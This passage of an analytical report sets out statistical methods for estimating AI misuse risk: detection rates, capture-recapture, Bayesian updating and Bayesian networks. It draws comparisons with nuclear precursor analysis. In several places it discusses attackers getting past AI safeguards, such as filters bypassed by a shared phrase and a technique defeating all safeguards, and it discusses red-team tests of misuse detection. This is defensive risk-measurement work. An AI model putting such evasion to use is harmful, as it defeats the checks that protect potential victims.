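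The 832 banned accounts are hard to use as a baseline because Anthropic changed its detection methods after analysing them. It updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and extended detection to more of the behaviour it had found. If it bans 1,200 accounts the following year, the increase alone will not show whether there were more attackers. Knowing how Anthropic discovered each case would help, since a rise that came entirely from the updated classifiers would mean something different from a rise in victim reports.

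### Estimating what goes undetected

The easiest improvement would be for developers to publish how many accounts were active, how many the detectors flagged, how many of those a person reviewed, and how many turned out to be misuse. Companies may object that user numbers are commercially sensitive and that detailed detection rates would help attackers, but they could give the exact figures to a regulator and publish only ranges. These figures would show whether a rise in cases came with a rise in users or in reviews, though not how much misuse the detectors missed.

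Counts also need stable definitions. A developer should decide whether it is counting accounts, people or operations, and what evidence is enough to count a suspicion as a case. The group that Anthropic caught developing a drone swarm had nine known accounts, eight of which it used only for ordinary freelance work, so it could count as one case or nine depending on the rule. The rules will have to change as criminals' methods change, and when they do, the developer can publish both the old and the new count for a year.

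A developer can directly measure its detection probability (the chance that it notices and records a given case of misuse) by planting test cases. Its red team behaves like criminals on ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the investigators, and counts how many of the accounts the investigators find. If they find 40 of 100, the detection probability is about 40%, plus or minus roughly ten percentage points. The developer needs this number to correct its case count when it re-estimates the number of attempts.

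But an average can hide large differences. The investigators might have found 35 of 50 crude test cases but only 5 of 50 careful ones. If real criminals were evenly divided between the two types, seven of every eight detected cases would be crude. If nearly all were careful, the true detection probability would be much closer to 10% than to the 40% average.

Red teams can also only plant cases that use methods they can think of, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high for new methods. Planted cases have no real victims who might complain to the police or the press, so the rate is too low for crimes that usually come to light that way.

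Another method compares two independent sources that overlap. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations and call it capture-recapture. In an invented example, a developer finds 40 extortion operations that used its model in one year. A security company, working from the victims' side, finds 30, and 12 of them are also on the developer's list. The developer has therefore found 12 of the security company's 30 cases, or 40%. If it found the same share of all operations, the total is

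40 ÷ 0.40 = 100 operations

Together, the two organisations know of 58 (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are unknown to both. The estimate depends heavily on the number of matches. With 8 matches instead of 12, the estimated total would be 150, and with 16 it would be 75.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. In real threat intelligence, this assumption fails in both directions. Anthropic discovered a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, so that case would be on both lists because one organisation told the other. Tips like this raise the number of matches and make the estimated total too low. Careful criminals who avoid both organisations also make the estimate too low. But when a developer bans someone before the attack begins, no victim calls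 the security company, which lowers the number of matches and makes the estimate too high.

Matching cases can be difficult too, because organisations give the same attackers different names. Anthropic tracks one Russian espionage group as GTG-20006 and considers it consistent with public reporting on a group called Midnight Blizzard. In July 2026, Microsoft described one of the group's methods under the name CaptiveCrunch. An analyst who missed such a connection would count one operation twice and lose a match, and both errors would inflate the estimate.

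Sharing information between developers would help with matching and reveal operations spread over several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. The dating-app network used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for suggested replies and profile pictures, so each developer saw only part of the fraud. Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies. Regular sharing would need common case numbers, because otherwise several developers might each count the whole operation as their own. Privacy law and competition between the companies would limit what they could exchange, and sharing would not supply logs for models that people run on their own computers.

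Sharing also makes capture-recapture less reliable, because each list influences the other. Developers can preserve some of its value by recording who found each case first, how, and when they told the others. An analyst can then leave out matches that exist only because of a tip.

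## Updating threat-model estimates with Bayes' rule

A developer that has counted its cases and estimated how many it misses still has to decide how far to revise its earlier estimate. In the extortion example, the developer estimated before release that there would be two attempts a year. If its investigators find three in the first three months, attempts may be far more common than it thought, or those months may have been unusual. Bayes' rule is a consistent way to weigh the earlier estimate against the new cases.

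### Bayes' rule for a single claim

In words, a claim becomes less believable when the evidence would be more probable if the claim were false than if it were true. In symbols:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

H is the claim, E is the evidence, and the bar means "given". The prior, P(H), is the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior, P(H | E), is its probability afterwards. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, whether or not the claim is true.

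Suppose the developer was 90% sure that extortion takes a skilled team, and an investigator then attributes a case to one unskilled person. If the claim is true, the report must be a mistake, perhaps because accomplices stayed out of sight. The developer puts the chance of receiving such a mistaken report at 2%. If the claim is false, it puts the chance of such a report at 40%. The probability that extortion takes a skilled team falls to

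(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 31%

The claim still has almost a one-in-three chance of being true only because the report might be wrong. If the police then confirm that the person worked alone, and the chance of a mistake drops to 0.1%, the claim's probability falls to about 2%. A second, independent report as reliable as the first would have much the same effect, but a second article about the same case would add almost nothing.

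### Updating the number of attempts

A yearly rate can take many values, so the developer needs a probability for each. The usual tool is the gamma-Poisson model, which nuclear engineers also use for equipment failures.

The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently at a steady average rate. If there are λ (lambda) attempts a year and the developer detects each one with probability p, the number it detects in t years has a mean of λpt. The probability of detecting exactly k is

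P(k | λ) = e^(−λpt) × (λpt)^k ÷ k!

The gamma distribution describes what the developer believed about λ beforehand. Gamma(a, b) has a mean of a ÷ b, and the weight it gives to each value of λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Multiplying the two expressions, and dropping the factors that don't contain λ, gives

λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+pt)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, so the whole update consists of two additions:

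prior Gamma(a, b) → posterior Gamma(a + k, b + pt)

The developer adds the number of detected cases to a, and adds the length of the observation period, multiplied by the detection probability, to b. The prior therefore works like an imaginary record of a cases in b years of perfect observation.

For the extortion example, let a = 0.5 and b = 0.25 years, which gives the original mean of two attempts a year. This is a weak prior, worth half a case in three months. It allows a 5% chance that the true rate is above 7.7. The developer then watches for three months, so t = 0.25. If it finds three attempts and detects one in five, the new mean is

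(0.5 + 3) ÷ (0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 3.5 ÷ 0.30 = 11.7 attempts a year

The posterior puts 90% of its probability between 3.6 and 23. The table shows how the mean depends on the detection probability.

| Detection probability | Rate that three detections alone would suggest | Mean after three detections | Mean after no detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 a year | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 60 a year | 11.7 | 1.7 |
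| 0.05 | 240 a year | 13.3 | 1.9 |

Three months without a case halve the developer's estimate if it detects every attempt, but barely change the estimate if it detects one in twenty. At that lower detection rate, the developer would find nothing in 78% of three-month periods even if there were 20 attempts a year.

Three detections raise the estimate more when detection is weak, because each implies many missed cases. But the posterior mean cannot exceed 14 (3.5 ÷ 0.25), however small the detection probability p is. Three months with a weak detector count as only a few days of perfect observation, while the prior counts as three months of it and so limits the estimate.

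### Rate and detection probability

The formula for the number of detections contains λ and p only as a product. The average is three detections in three months whether there are 12 attempts a year and all are detected, 60 and one in five is detected, or 240 and one in twenty is detected. More years of the same case counts would give a more precise estimate of the product but could not distinguish between these three pairs.

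A developer that doesn't know p might try to estimate both p and the rate from the same cases. Suppose it considers detection probabilities of 1, 0.2 and 0.05 equally likely and applies Bayes' rule to both unknowns at once. After three detections, it would be 95% confident that its detection is perfect, and its estimate of the rate would be only 7.2. The cases don't support that confidence, which arises because the prior made high rates improbable and a low rate is most likely to produce three detections if the developer sees every attempt. The developer should therefore estimate p from separate evidence, such as planted test accounts, and repeat the calculation for a range of values.

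Before accepting the new mean, the developer should also check how surprising the cases were. Under its prior, with a detection probability of 0.2, the chance of three or more detections in three months was only about 1 in 650. A result that unlikely suggests that the model is missing something, such as a second group of attackers. The developer should then model the lone criminals separately, as the first section recommended. The calculations here use a single group only to keep the arithmetic simple.

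### Updating the chance of success

The matching distribution for a probability is the beta. Beta(c, d) has a mean of c ÷ (c + d), and after s successes and f failures it becomes Beta(c + s, d + f). The developer can write its original 10% as Beta(1, 9), which is equivalent to one success in ten earlier attempts.

Suppose one of the three detected attempts succeeded and two failed. The posterior is Beta(2, 11), with a mean of 2 ÷ 13, or 15%. The developer can make this update only because it also counted the failures. Its uncertainty remains large, with 90% of the probability between about 3% and 34%.

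With a detection probability of 0.2, the expected number of successful extortions becomes

11.7 × 0.154 = 1.8 a year

The original estimate was 2 attempts a year × 0.10 = 0.2 successes a year. At $1 million per success, expected harm rises from $0.2 million to $1.8 million a year. Most of the increase comes from the number of attempts, which grew almost sixfold, while the success rate grew by about half.

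### When the assumptions fail

The Poisson distribution assumes that attempts are independent. If one person made all three, the developer has learned of only one new attacker. Counting attackers instead of attempts, with the same prior, gives a mean of 1.5 ÷ 0.30 = 5 attackers a year, and the developer would need a separate estimate of how many companies each attacker targets. Murray and colleagues had a similar problem when modelling cyberattacks, because one phishing campaign can reach thousands of people but each resulting break-in has its own chance of success. They assumed that preparing the campaign would succeed and modelled the individual break-ins.

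The model also assumes that every attempt is equally easy to detect. Victims report successful extortions, while a failed attempt may leave only a log entry. If the developer is three times as likely to detect a success as a failure, one success among three detected attempts suggests a true success rate of one in seven instead of one in three. A detector that works best on clumsy attackers makes the estimated success rate too low.

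Counting an attempt as a failure when the developer stopped it would make attackers look less capable than they are, because undetected attackers aren't interrupted this way. Suppose the developer banned two of the three accounts before the attackers had finished. Leaving those two attempts out gives Beta(2, 9), with a mean of 18%.

Multiplying the two means is correct only if the number of attempts and the chance of success are unrelated. In the extortion example they are related, because the discovery that one unskilled person can do the job probably means both more attempts and a lower success rate.

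### Linking the parameters in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can represent this connection. Each variable is a node with possible states, and an arrow runs from each variable to those it influences. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When an analyst sets one node to the state investigators observed, software uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the other nodes.

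A hypothetical network for the extortion example has one node for the skill the crime requires. The required skill influences the investigator's report, the number of attempts and the chance of success.

| | The crime takes a skilled team | One unskilled person can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the report | 90% | 10% |
| Attempts a year | 1 | 11 |
| Chance of success | 10.5% | 5.5% |
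| Probability after the report | 31% | 69% |

Before the report, the averages match the developer's original estimates of two attempts a year and a 10% chance of success. After it, the expected number of attempts rises to 7.9 a year and the average chance of success falls to 7%, even though nobody has counted any cases. The expected number of successes is now 0.45 a year. Multiplying the new averages would give 0.56, which is too high because the additional attempts come from the less successful group.

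Bayesian networks become harder to fill in as they grow. A node with five others pointing to it, each with three states, needs probabilities for 243 combinations of their states. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in January 2026 that developers use Bayesian networks to set thresholds for cyber risk. Most existing thresholds are yes-or-no tests of what a model can do, often with undefined words such as "meaningful". A network could instead estimate the probability that risk has reached a level such as "high" or "intolerable". An analyst could also work backwards from a harmful outcome to its likely causes, or vary one node at a time to see which matters most.

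Their worked case is phishing, in which criminals trick people with deceptive messages. Its nodes include how credible the message is, who the attacker is, how often defences detect the message and how quickly defenders adapt. The published evidence they collected for such nodes varies in strength. One experiment bears directly on the chance of success: 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages that an automated AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. They also cite a rough quadrupling in the number of phishing attacks counted between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. This is much weaker evidence about AI, since criminals had other reasons to expand their operations and the count doesn't show which attacks used AI.

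In the Berkeley proposal, the analyst combines expert opinion with field data by treating each expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, with more for a more confident expert, and then adding the real observations. The developer's Beta(1, 9) is an estimate of 10% with the weight of ten observations. If the same estimate had the weight of 100 observations, one success in three attempts would raise it only to 10.7%. With the weight of two, it would rise to 24%.

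The weights therefore matter a lot, and experts' confidence is a doubtful basis for setting them. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. The group's average may itself be wrong, but this suggests that some experts were much better than others at recognising how uncertain they should be.

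Jackson and colleagues describe how field data would update the network, but they don't appear to have carried out an update. They suggest that future research test whether a network given earlier data would have predicted the 2025 extortion and espionage campaigns that Anthropic uncovered. This test would be worth doing, provided that the analysts fixed the network's structure without using their knowledge of those campaigns.

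### Estimates from benchmarks and experts

The nine cyber risk models by Murray, of the research organisation SaferAI, and colleagues contain far more numbers. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with data theft, the sale of stolen access and attacks that overload a website in between. Ransomware against companies and sabotage of infrastructure sites each have two models, one for small targets and one for large ones.

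Each model divides an attack into steps, such as getting in, running malicious code and moving through the network. The attack succeeds only if every step does. The analyst estimates the chance that each step works given that the earlier ones did, then multiplies these probabilities. Small improvements at each step can therefore greatly increase the overall chance of success. In a five-step attack, raising each step's chance from 80% to 90% raises the attack's chance from 33% to 59%.

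Experts started from a baseline with little or no useful AI and had to re-estimate the parameters for each of five benchmark tasks. This is slow work. For the model of ransomware against small companies, each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons, and then do a second round. The researchers approached 43 specialists, but only nine agreed to take part, and they covered only this scenario.

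For the other eight, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts. On the one scenario that allowed a comparison with human experts, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts did worst on the quantities, which are also where laboratory tests help least, so relying on their estimates could lead people to underestimate the risk.

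In the models, the AI available in October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still if AI could reliably solve every benchmark task. No single parameter accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also replaced the baseline's wide, skewed ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the average by removing the rare large values. That part of the fall is an artefact of the method, rather than evidence about attackers.

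Murray and colleagues used past incidents to set the baseline, but don't appear to have updated the models with later cases of misuse. A new benchmark score changes the models' estimates, but a surge in extortion by people acting alone would not change them unless someone revised the parameters. The researchers chose beta distributions for probabilities partly because these distributions are easy to update with counts of successes and failures. Field data could therefore update the estimates for individual steps in the way shown above, if anyone had reliable counts for each step.

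The threat models also assume that criminals have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance of getting past the safeguards. A developer estimating the risk from its own model would need this factor, and its records of blocked and successful requests would help estimate it.

### Attackers' time and the effect of safeguards

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues puts safeguards at the centre. Its formula is close to the one for extortion:

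expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long novices persist. If a novice can send three harmful requests a day, 30 requests take ten days. Suppose getting past the filters for those requests takes another 20 days. The novice then has the same chance of success after 30 days with safeguards as after ten days without them.

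As an invented example, suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, half by people who give up after 30 days and half by people who give up after 90. Without safeguards, the chance of success is 0.1% after ten days, 1% after 30 and 5% after 90, so the average across attempts is 3%, or 0.6 successes a year. If safeguards always use up two-thirds of a novice's time, the two groups have only ten and 30 days of productive work, and the average falls to 0.55%, or 0.11 successes a year. The developer would still have to subtract what novices could achieve without the assistant.

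Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The developer in it is hypothetical, so they had no real misuse data to update it with. After release, the red team keeps looking for ways past the safeguards, including on social media and black markets, and its findings are used to update the estimate of how long evasion takes. Experts estimate the number of attempts and how long novices persist. Records of misuse could be used to update both estimates, but if the developer bans an account after ten days, the record shows only that the user was willing to spend at least ten days.

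Such records could also test an assumption in their simulation of a sudden failure. In their example, a technique that defeats all the safeguards becomes available, and the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that responds within one month acts in time. The simulation assumes that the technique doesn't change how many people attempt misuse or when. If news of it brought in new attackers, the developer would have less time. Investigators could check for this by comparing attempts before and after such techniques became public.

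### When the prior determines the answer

Misuse data are sparse, so the results of all these methods depend partly on what the developer assumed. The next table shows how much the assumption matters in the extortion example, using three priors with different means but the same a of 0.5. The developer detects one attempt in five and finds 12 a year, which on its own suggests a true rate of 60 a year.

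| Mean of the prior | After 3 months (3 detections) | After 1 year (12 detections) | After 5 years (60 detections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a year | 11.7 | 27.8 | 48.4 |
| 10 a year | 35.0 | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| 50 a year | 58.3 | 59.5 | 59.9 |

The estimates do converge, but a developer can't wait five years for that. The prior's confidence matters as well as its mean. A Gamma(5, 2.5) prior also has a mean of two but carries ten times the weight, so three detections in three months would raise the estimate only to 3.1.

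The developer should therefore publish, or at least record, the result for a range of plausible priors chosen before it looks at the cases. At a 15% chance of success and $1 million per success, the three priors in the table give expected harm of $1.8 million, $5.4 million and $9.0 million after three months. All three are below a limit of $10 million, so the choice of prior wouldn't affect the decision. If the limit is $5 million, only the first prior keeps expected harm below it, and the developer can't honestly claim that the data show the risk is acceptable. It could then restrict access temporarily or pay for better evidence on the disputed parameter.

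Disagreement between whole models can be useful in the same way. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe expected the field to need several models with different structures, as in weather forecasting, where models are averaged with weights based on their past accuracy. AI risk models have no such record yet, so any weights would depend largely on judgement. But two models that give different estimates of total risk may still point to the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most, and choosing a safeguard is often the decision a developer has to make.

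### When attackers change their behaviour

The gamma-Poisson model assumes that the true rate is constant, so a case from five years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. But criminals adapt in much less than five years. Murray and colleagues cite the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. They conclude that developers will constantly have to adapt or replace their risk models.

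A simple remedy is for the developer to discount old data by multiplying both a and b by a number between 0 and 1 before each update. This leaves the mean unchanged but gives the old evidence less weight.

Suppose that after several quiet years the developer's estimate is Gamma(2.5, 1.25), with a mean of two attempts a year. It then finds three cases in three months, with a detection probability of 0.2. If it gives the old evidence full weight, the mean rises to 4.2 attempts a year. If it first halves that weight, the mean rises to 6.3, and if it keeps only a quarter, to 10.0.

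Heavy discounting makes the estimate react quickly to real changes, but also to chance clusters of cases. A developer that halves the weight of its record every year will never have more than about two years' worth of evidence, however long it collects data. It should choose the discount before seeing the cases, since otherwise it could choose the one that gives the estimate it wants. If it knows of a specific change, such as a new model that automates a step criminals used to do by hand, it is better to start a new estimate from that date with a wider prior.

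Discounting can't predict the next change or capture the effect of the developer's own response. If a wave of bans drives criminals to another company's model, detected attempts would fall and the developer would correctly lower its estimate for its own model, but the number of victims might stay the same.

### How precise the numbers are

A figure such as 1.8 successful extortions a year may be calculated partly from a guess, even though it looks like a measurement. Participants in the workshop worried that detailed models can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that some results may change significantly when analysts vary uncertain inputs within a plausible range.

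Murray and colleagues defend the use of specific numbers by arguing that they help experts find out exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "moderate" may have very different rates in mind. If one expects ten attempts a year and the other expects 100, they can compare their reasons and look for evidence that would settle the question.

That is a good reason to calculate with numbers, but it doesn't justify reporting them to the nearest tenth. In the extortion example, lowering the detection probability from 1 to 0.05 raises the expected number of successes only from 1.1 to 2.1 a year, while changing the prior raises it to nine. A fair summary would be "somewhere between one and ten a year, up from an earlier estimate of 0.2". Even this range doesn't account for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

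The average can also hide what matters most to decision-makers. An expected harm of $1.8 million a year could mean about two $1 million losses every year, or one $180 million loss every century. Murray and colleagues point out that experts struggle to account for rare, extreme losses when estimating an average, and suggest modelling such losses separately. Decision-makers may also prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

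### Scenarios that nobody listed

Bayes' rule can only redistribute belief among possibilities that are already in the model. If the developer gave lone extortionists a probability of zero, no number of cases would raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If nobody had thought of them, the model would have no parameter to update.

Murray and colleagues describe a version of this problem for attacks that don't happen today, such as amateurs targeting the control systems of a uranium plant. Experts can estimate that AI will double the existing number of attackers, but if that number is zero, they have to make up a number. The researchers consider entirely new kinds of attack to be outside the scope of their method.

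The developer can at least make such gaps visible by keeping a category for cases that fit no scenario and by not assigning zero probability to anything merely improbable. If two of the ten cases it confirms in a year fall into this category, its scenarios cover only about 80% of the misuse it detects, and probably less of the misuse it misses. An analyst then has to read those two cases and decide whether they need a new scenario.

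A new scenario needs a prior, and the developer can easily use the same evidence both to set that prior and to update it. Suppose it adds a scenario for lone extortionists because it found three, and uses those three to set the prior at 12 a year. If it then updates on the same three, it counts them twice. It should base the prior on other information, such as the number of similar crimes committed without AI, or use the first cases to set the prior and update only on later ones.

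### Updating without reliable numbers

For many threats, particularly biological weapons, the developer will have neither a count of attempts nor a useful detection probability. It can still ask how much more likely the evidence is if the assumption is false than if it is true, which is the ratio Bayes' rule uses to update an estimate.

Analysts could agree in advance on a rough scale for the strength of evidence. Evidence against an assumption might count as weak if it is about twice as likely when the assumption is false as when it is true, moderate if it is five times as likely, and strong if it is 20 times as likely. A developer that was 90% confident in an assumption would then be about 82% confident after one weak finding, 64% after one moderate finding and 31% after one strong one. Two moderate findings would reduce its confidence to 26%, but only if they were independent. Several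 reports that rely on the same investigator count as one finding.

Analysts who distrust even these numbers can skip the calculation and record, for each finding, which assumption it bears on, in which direction, how strongly and why. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar approach, an adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment to AI in which assessors assign risks to broad bands and document their assumptions and uncertainties.

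Broad bands can hide a gradual change, because each weak finding may be too small to move a risk from "low" to "moderate". The developer should therefore record the direction of each change even when the label stays the same, and review the findings together. On the scale above, five independent weak findings would together be 32 times as likely if the assumption were false as if it were true, and would reduce 90% confidence in the assumption to 22%.

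## How nuclear plants feed operating experience into risk models

Nuclear engineers also estimate the risk of accidents that almost never happen, but they have better data than AI developers. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident into events, gives each event a probability and combines the probabilities. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects plants, requires them to report certain failures, and uses what it learns to correct its own risk model of each plant. AI developers could copy much of this procedure, but its failure statistics depend on conditions that misuse mostly doesn't meet.

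### From an event report to a repair

The industry's name for this information is operating experience. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) includes a minor case from the Cooper plant in Nebraska. In August 2022, operators started a pump in a cooling system, and about six hours later an alarm warned that a bearing was overheating. The case went through five steps:

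1. Report the event. Federal rules require plants to report specified kinds of failure to the NRC. Cooper did so in March 2024, 18 months after the alarm.
2. Screen the report. Reviewers compare it with written criteria to decide whether it needs a closer look. This one did, because the pump belonged to a safety-related system.
3. Find the cause. The plant found that someone had overtightened a nut when replacing the pump four weeks before the alarm. NRC inspectors found that the plant's work instructions left out the manufacturer's directions for installing the bearing.
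4. Share the lesson. The NRC publishes event reports on its website, where other plants can read them.
5. Correct the problem. The plant had the pump working again within five days, but preventing a repeat also means correcting the instructions.

According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, Congress requires the agency to run a separate programme for problems that affect more than one plant. A problem qualifies only if it could significantly affect safety, involves at least two facilities and is not already covered by another programme, among other conditions. The NRC tracks each qualifying problem until every required action is complete.

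The failure data also go into the risk models. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, gives the NRC records of how components perform in operation and in tests, and the NRC uses these records in its model of each plant. A faulty pump can therefore lead to both a repair and a revised failure rate. Banning an account or fixing a filter after AI misuse is like repairing the pump, but doesn't by itself update the risk assessment.

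### Keeping the model up to date

A PRA combines two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. Jackson and colleagues note that the NRC first used them on a large scale in a 1975 study of reactor accidents. An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of all emergency power, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

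A plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) becomes outdated as the plant replaces equipment, changes its procedures and records new failures. Engineers update a "living PRA" to keep it consistent with the plant and its data. The NRC calls this upkeep "configuration control", and the industry standard that the NRC endorses requires the PRA to match the plant as built and as operated.

The NRC also requires companies with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, to update their PRA every four years until the plant closes for good. Only two of the 94 operating US reactors have such a licence. The NRC licensed the other 92 under an older two-step process. Inspectors received guidance on checking configuration control in January 2024, and the NRC plans a permanent change to its oversight for 2027.

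The EU Code's six-monthly updates are eight times as frequent as the NRC's four-yearly ones. The difference is reasonable because reactors change slowly, while a four-year-old assessment of an AI model would probably describe one that is no longer sold.

Detailed models also take a long time to build. In 2011 the NRC's commissioners ordered a full study of one site with two reactors, including its spent fuel and the health effects of a radioactive release. The study relies on plant information from about 2012, and the analysts separately estimate how much modifications made since then have reduced the risk. An AI developer working at this pace would release several newer AI models before it finished assessing the first.

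### Updating a failure rate

Nuclear analysts can use the same gamma-Poisson calculation as in the extortion example, with operating hours in place of years. Suppose records from many plants suggest that a certain pump fails once in 10,000 hours. The analyst writes this prior as Gamma(0.5, 5,000 hours), which has the weight of half a failure in 5,000 hours. One plant's own pumps then fail three times in 10,000 hours. The new estimate is

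(0.5 + 3) ÷ (5,000 + 10,000) = 2.3 failures in 10,000 hours

This lies between the industry's 1.0 and the plant's own 3.0. It is closer to the plant's figure because the plant's record covers twice as many hours as the prior represents.

The nuclear analyst has two advantages over the AI developer. The analyst's prior comes from records of similar pumps instead of experts' guesses about criminals. Regular tests also reveal most pump failures, so the probability of detecting one is close to 1.

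A small change in one rate can have a large effect on the whole model. If two of these pumps back each other up and fail independently, the chance that both fail rises by a factor of about 5.4 (2.33 × 2.33). But a faulty work instruction like Cooper's could damage every pump that mechanics rebuild with it, making both much more likely to fail together. Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure and model it separately.

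### Scoring near misses

Core damage is too rare to estimate its frequency by counting accidents, so the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme looks for precursors, events that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage. To score a precursor, analysts record the equipment failures in the plant's risk model, leave the other probabilities unchanged, and recalculate the chance of core damage (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024).

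As an invented example, suppose a plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year on average. It has two emergency generators, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed, and a steam-driven pump that fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage after a loss of grid power is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 in a million

With one generator already broken, it is 0.01 × 0.05, or 500 in a million. If the generator was broken for three months before anyone noticed, the chance of losing grid power in that time was about 0.75%. The fault therefore increased the probability of core damage by

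0.0075 × (500 − 5) in a million = 3.7 in a million

The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, so this fault qualifies even though the plant never lost power. If grid power had failed during those three months, the score would have been the full 500 in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at 100 in a million or above and "significant" at 1,000 in a million or above. It includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

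For events that start an accident sequence, such as a sudden shutdown, the threshold can be higher and depends on the plant. A transformer fire at Waterford in March 2024 scored 6 in a million but didn't count, because the threshold there was 18 in a million, the score for a standard loss of cooling at that plant. A loss of grid power at South Texas in July counted with a score of 4 in a million because that plant's threshold was lower.

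The NRC received 165 event reports in 2024 and screened out 141 of them. Of the 24 that analysts examined further, nine were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection of a fault for which the plant had filed no event report. In 2016 the NRC received 352 reports and found 11 precursors. Reports fell by more than half between the two years but precursors fell by only one, so counting reports alone would have suggested a much larger improvement in safety.

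The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Similarly, a developer's list of misuse cases could contain many petty frauds and two serious attacks that account for most of the risk.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reduced the flow of water to a steam generator. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times and then stuck open, so coolant escaped. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because an instrument indicated too much water in the system. The reactor was running at only about 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes the operators stopped the leak by closing another valve.

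Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, studied the event. They warned inside the company that operators could make the same mistake at full power, and they recommended new instructions. On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open on a Babcock & Wilcox reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident found that both the manufacturer and the NRC had looked into the Davis-Besse event, but that nobody had told other plants what their operators should do.

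The plant reported the event and the engineers found the cause, but the lesson didn't reach the people who needed it.

A better score would not necessarily have solved this. An expert committee had recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors, but the programme began only after the accident. When the NRC later scored the Davis-Besse event, it came to 1 in 1,000, just enough to be significant. But US plants had ten other significant precursors in the 18 months before Three Mile Island, and eight of them scored higher. One, at Rancho Seco in California, scored 300 times as high. An official working from the highest score down would have reached Davis-Besse near the end of the list. The event was urgent because other plants had the same type of reactor and operators with the same training.

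Precursor analysis has not prevented repeated trouble at one plant either. Davis-Besse had seven of the significant precursors on the NRC's list, which was complete to July 2024. Its last, in 2002, is also the most recent significant precursor at any US plant, and included corrosion of the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC responded by paying more attention to safety culture in its inspections.

### Does the method work for misuse?

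The failure-rate calculation relies on five conditions: many similar components, known ways of failing, stable rates, no adversary and compulsory reporting. AI misuse partly meets some of them.

Reactors contain many pumps and generators that do the same job, so analysts can pool data from different plants. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a modern AI model doesn't break down into parts with separate failure rates. For misuse, the closest equivalent to such a part is a safeguard, such as a filter on requests. A filter that checks millions of requests produces plenty of data on how often it misses crude attempts at misuse. But if one user finds a phrase that gets past the filter, the same phrase may work for everyone, so every copy of the filter can fail for the same reason. Such common-cause failures, which nuclear engineers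 treat as a special case, would be normal for AI safeguards.

The ways equipment fails are also well known. The NRC found no new type of component failure in its review of the ten years to 2024. According to Jackson and colleagues, the main obstacle to using the classical method for AI is that general-purpose systems in open-ended settings can fail in ways that nobody specified beforehand. The problem is smaller for familiar crimes such as extortion, which has had much the same steps for years, so a developer can list most of them. It is much harder to list the ways a future model could help someone make a weapon.

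Event rates at nuclear plants seem fairly stable, so old records are still useful. The NRC found no statistically significant trend in the overall rate of precursors over the decade, although with only 74 events it could have missed a modest one. An AI developer has to discount its old cases of misuse much faster, and may have little data left to pool.

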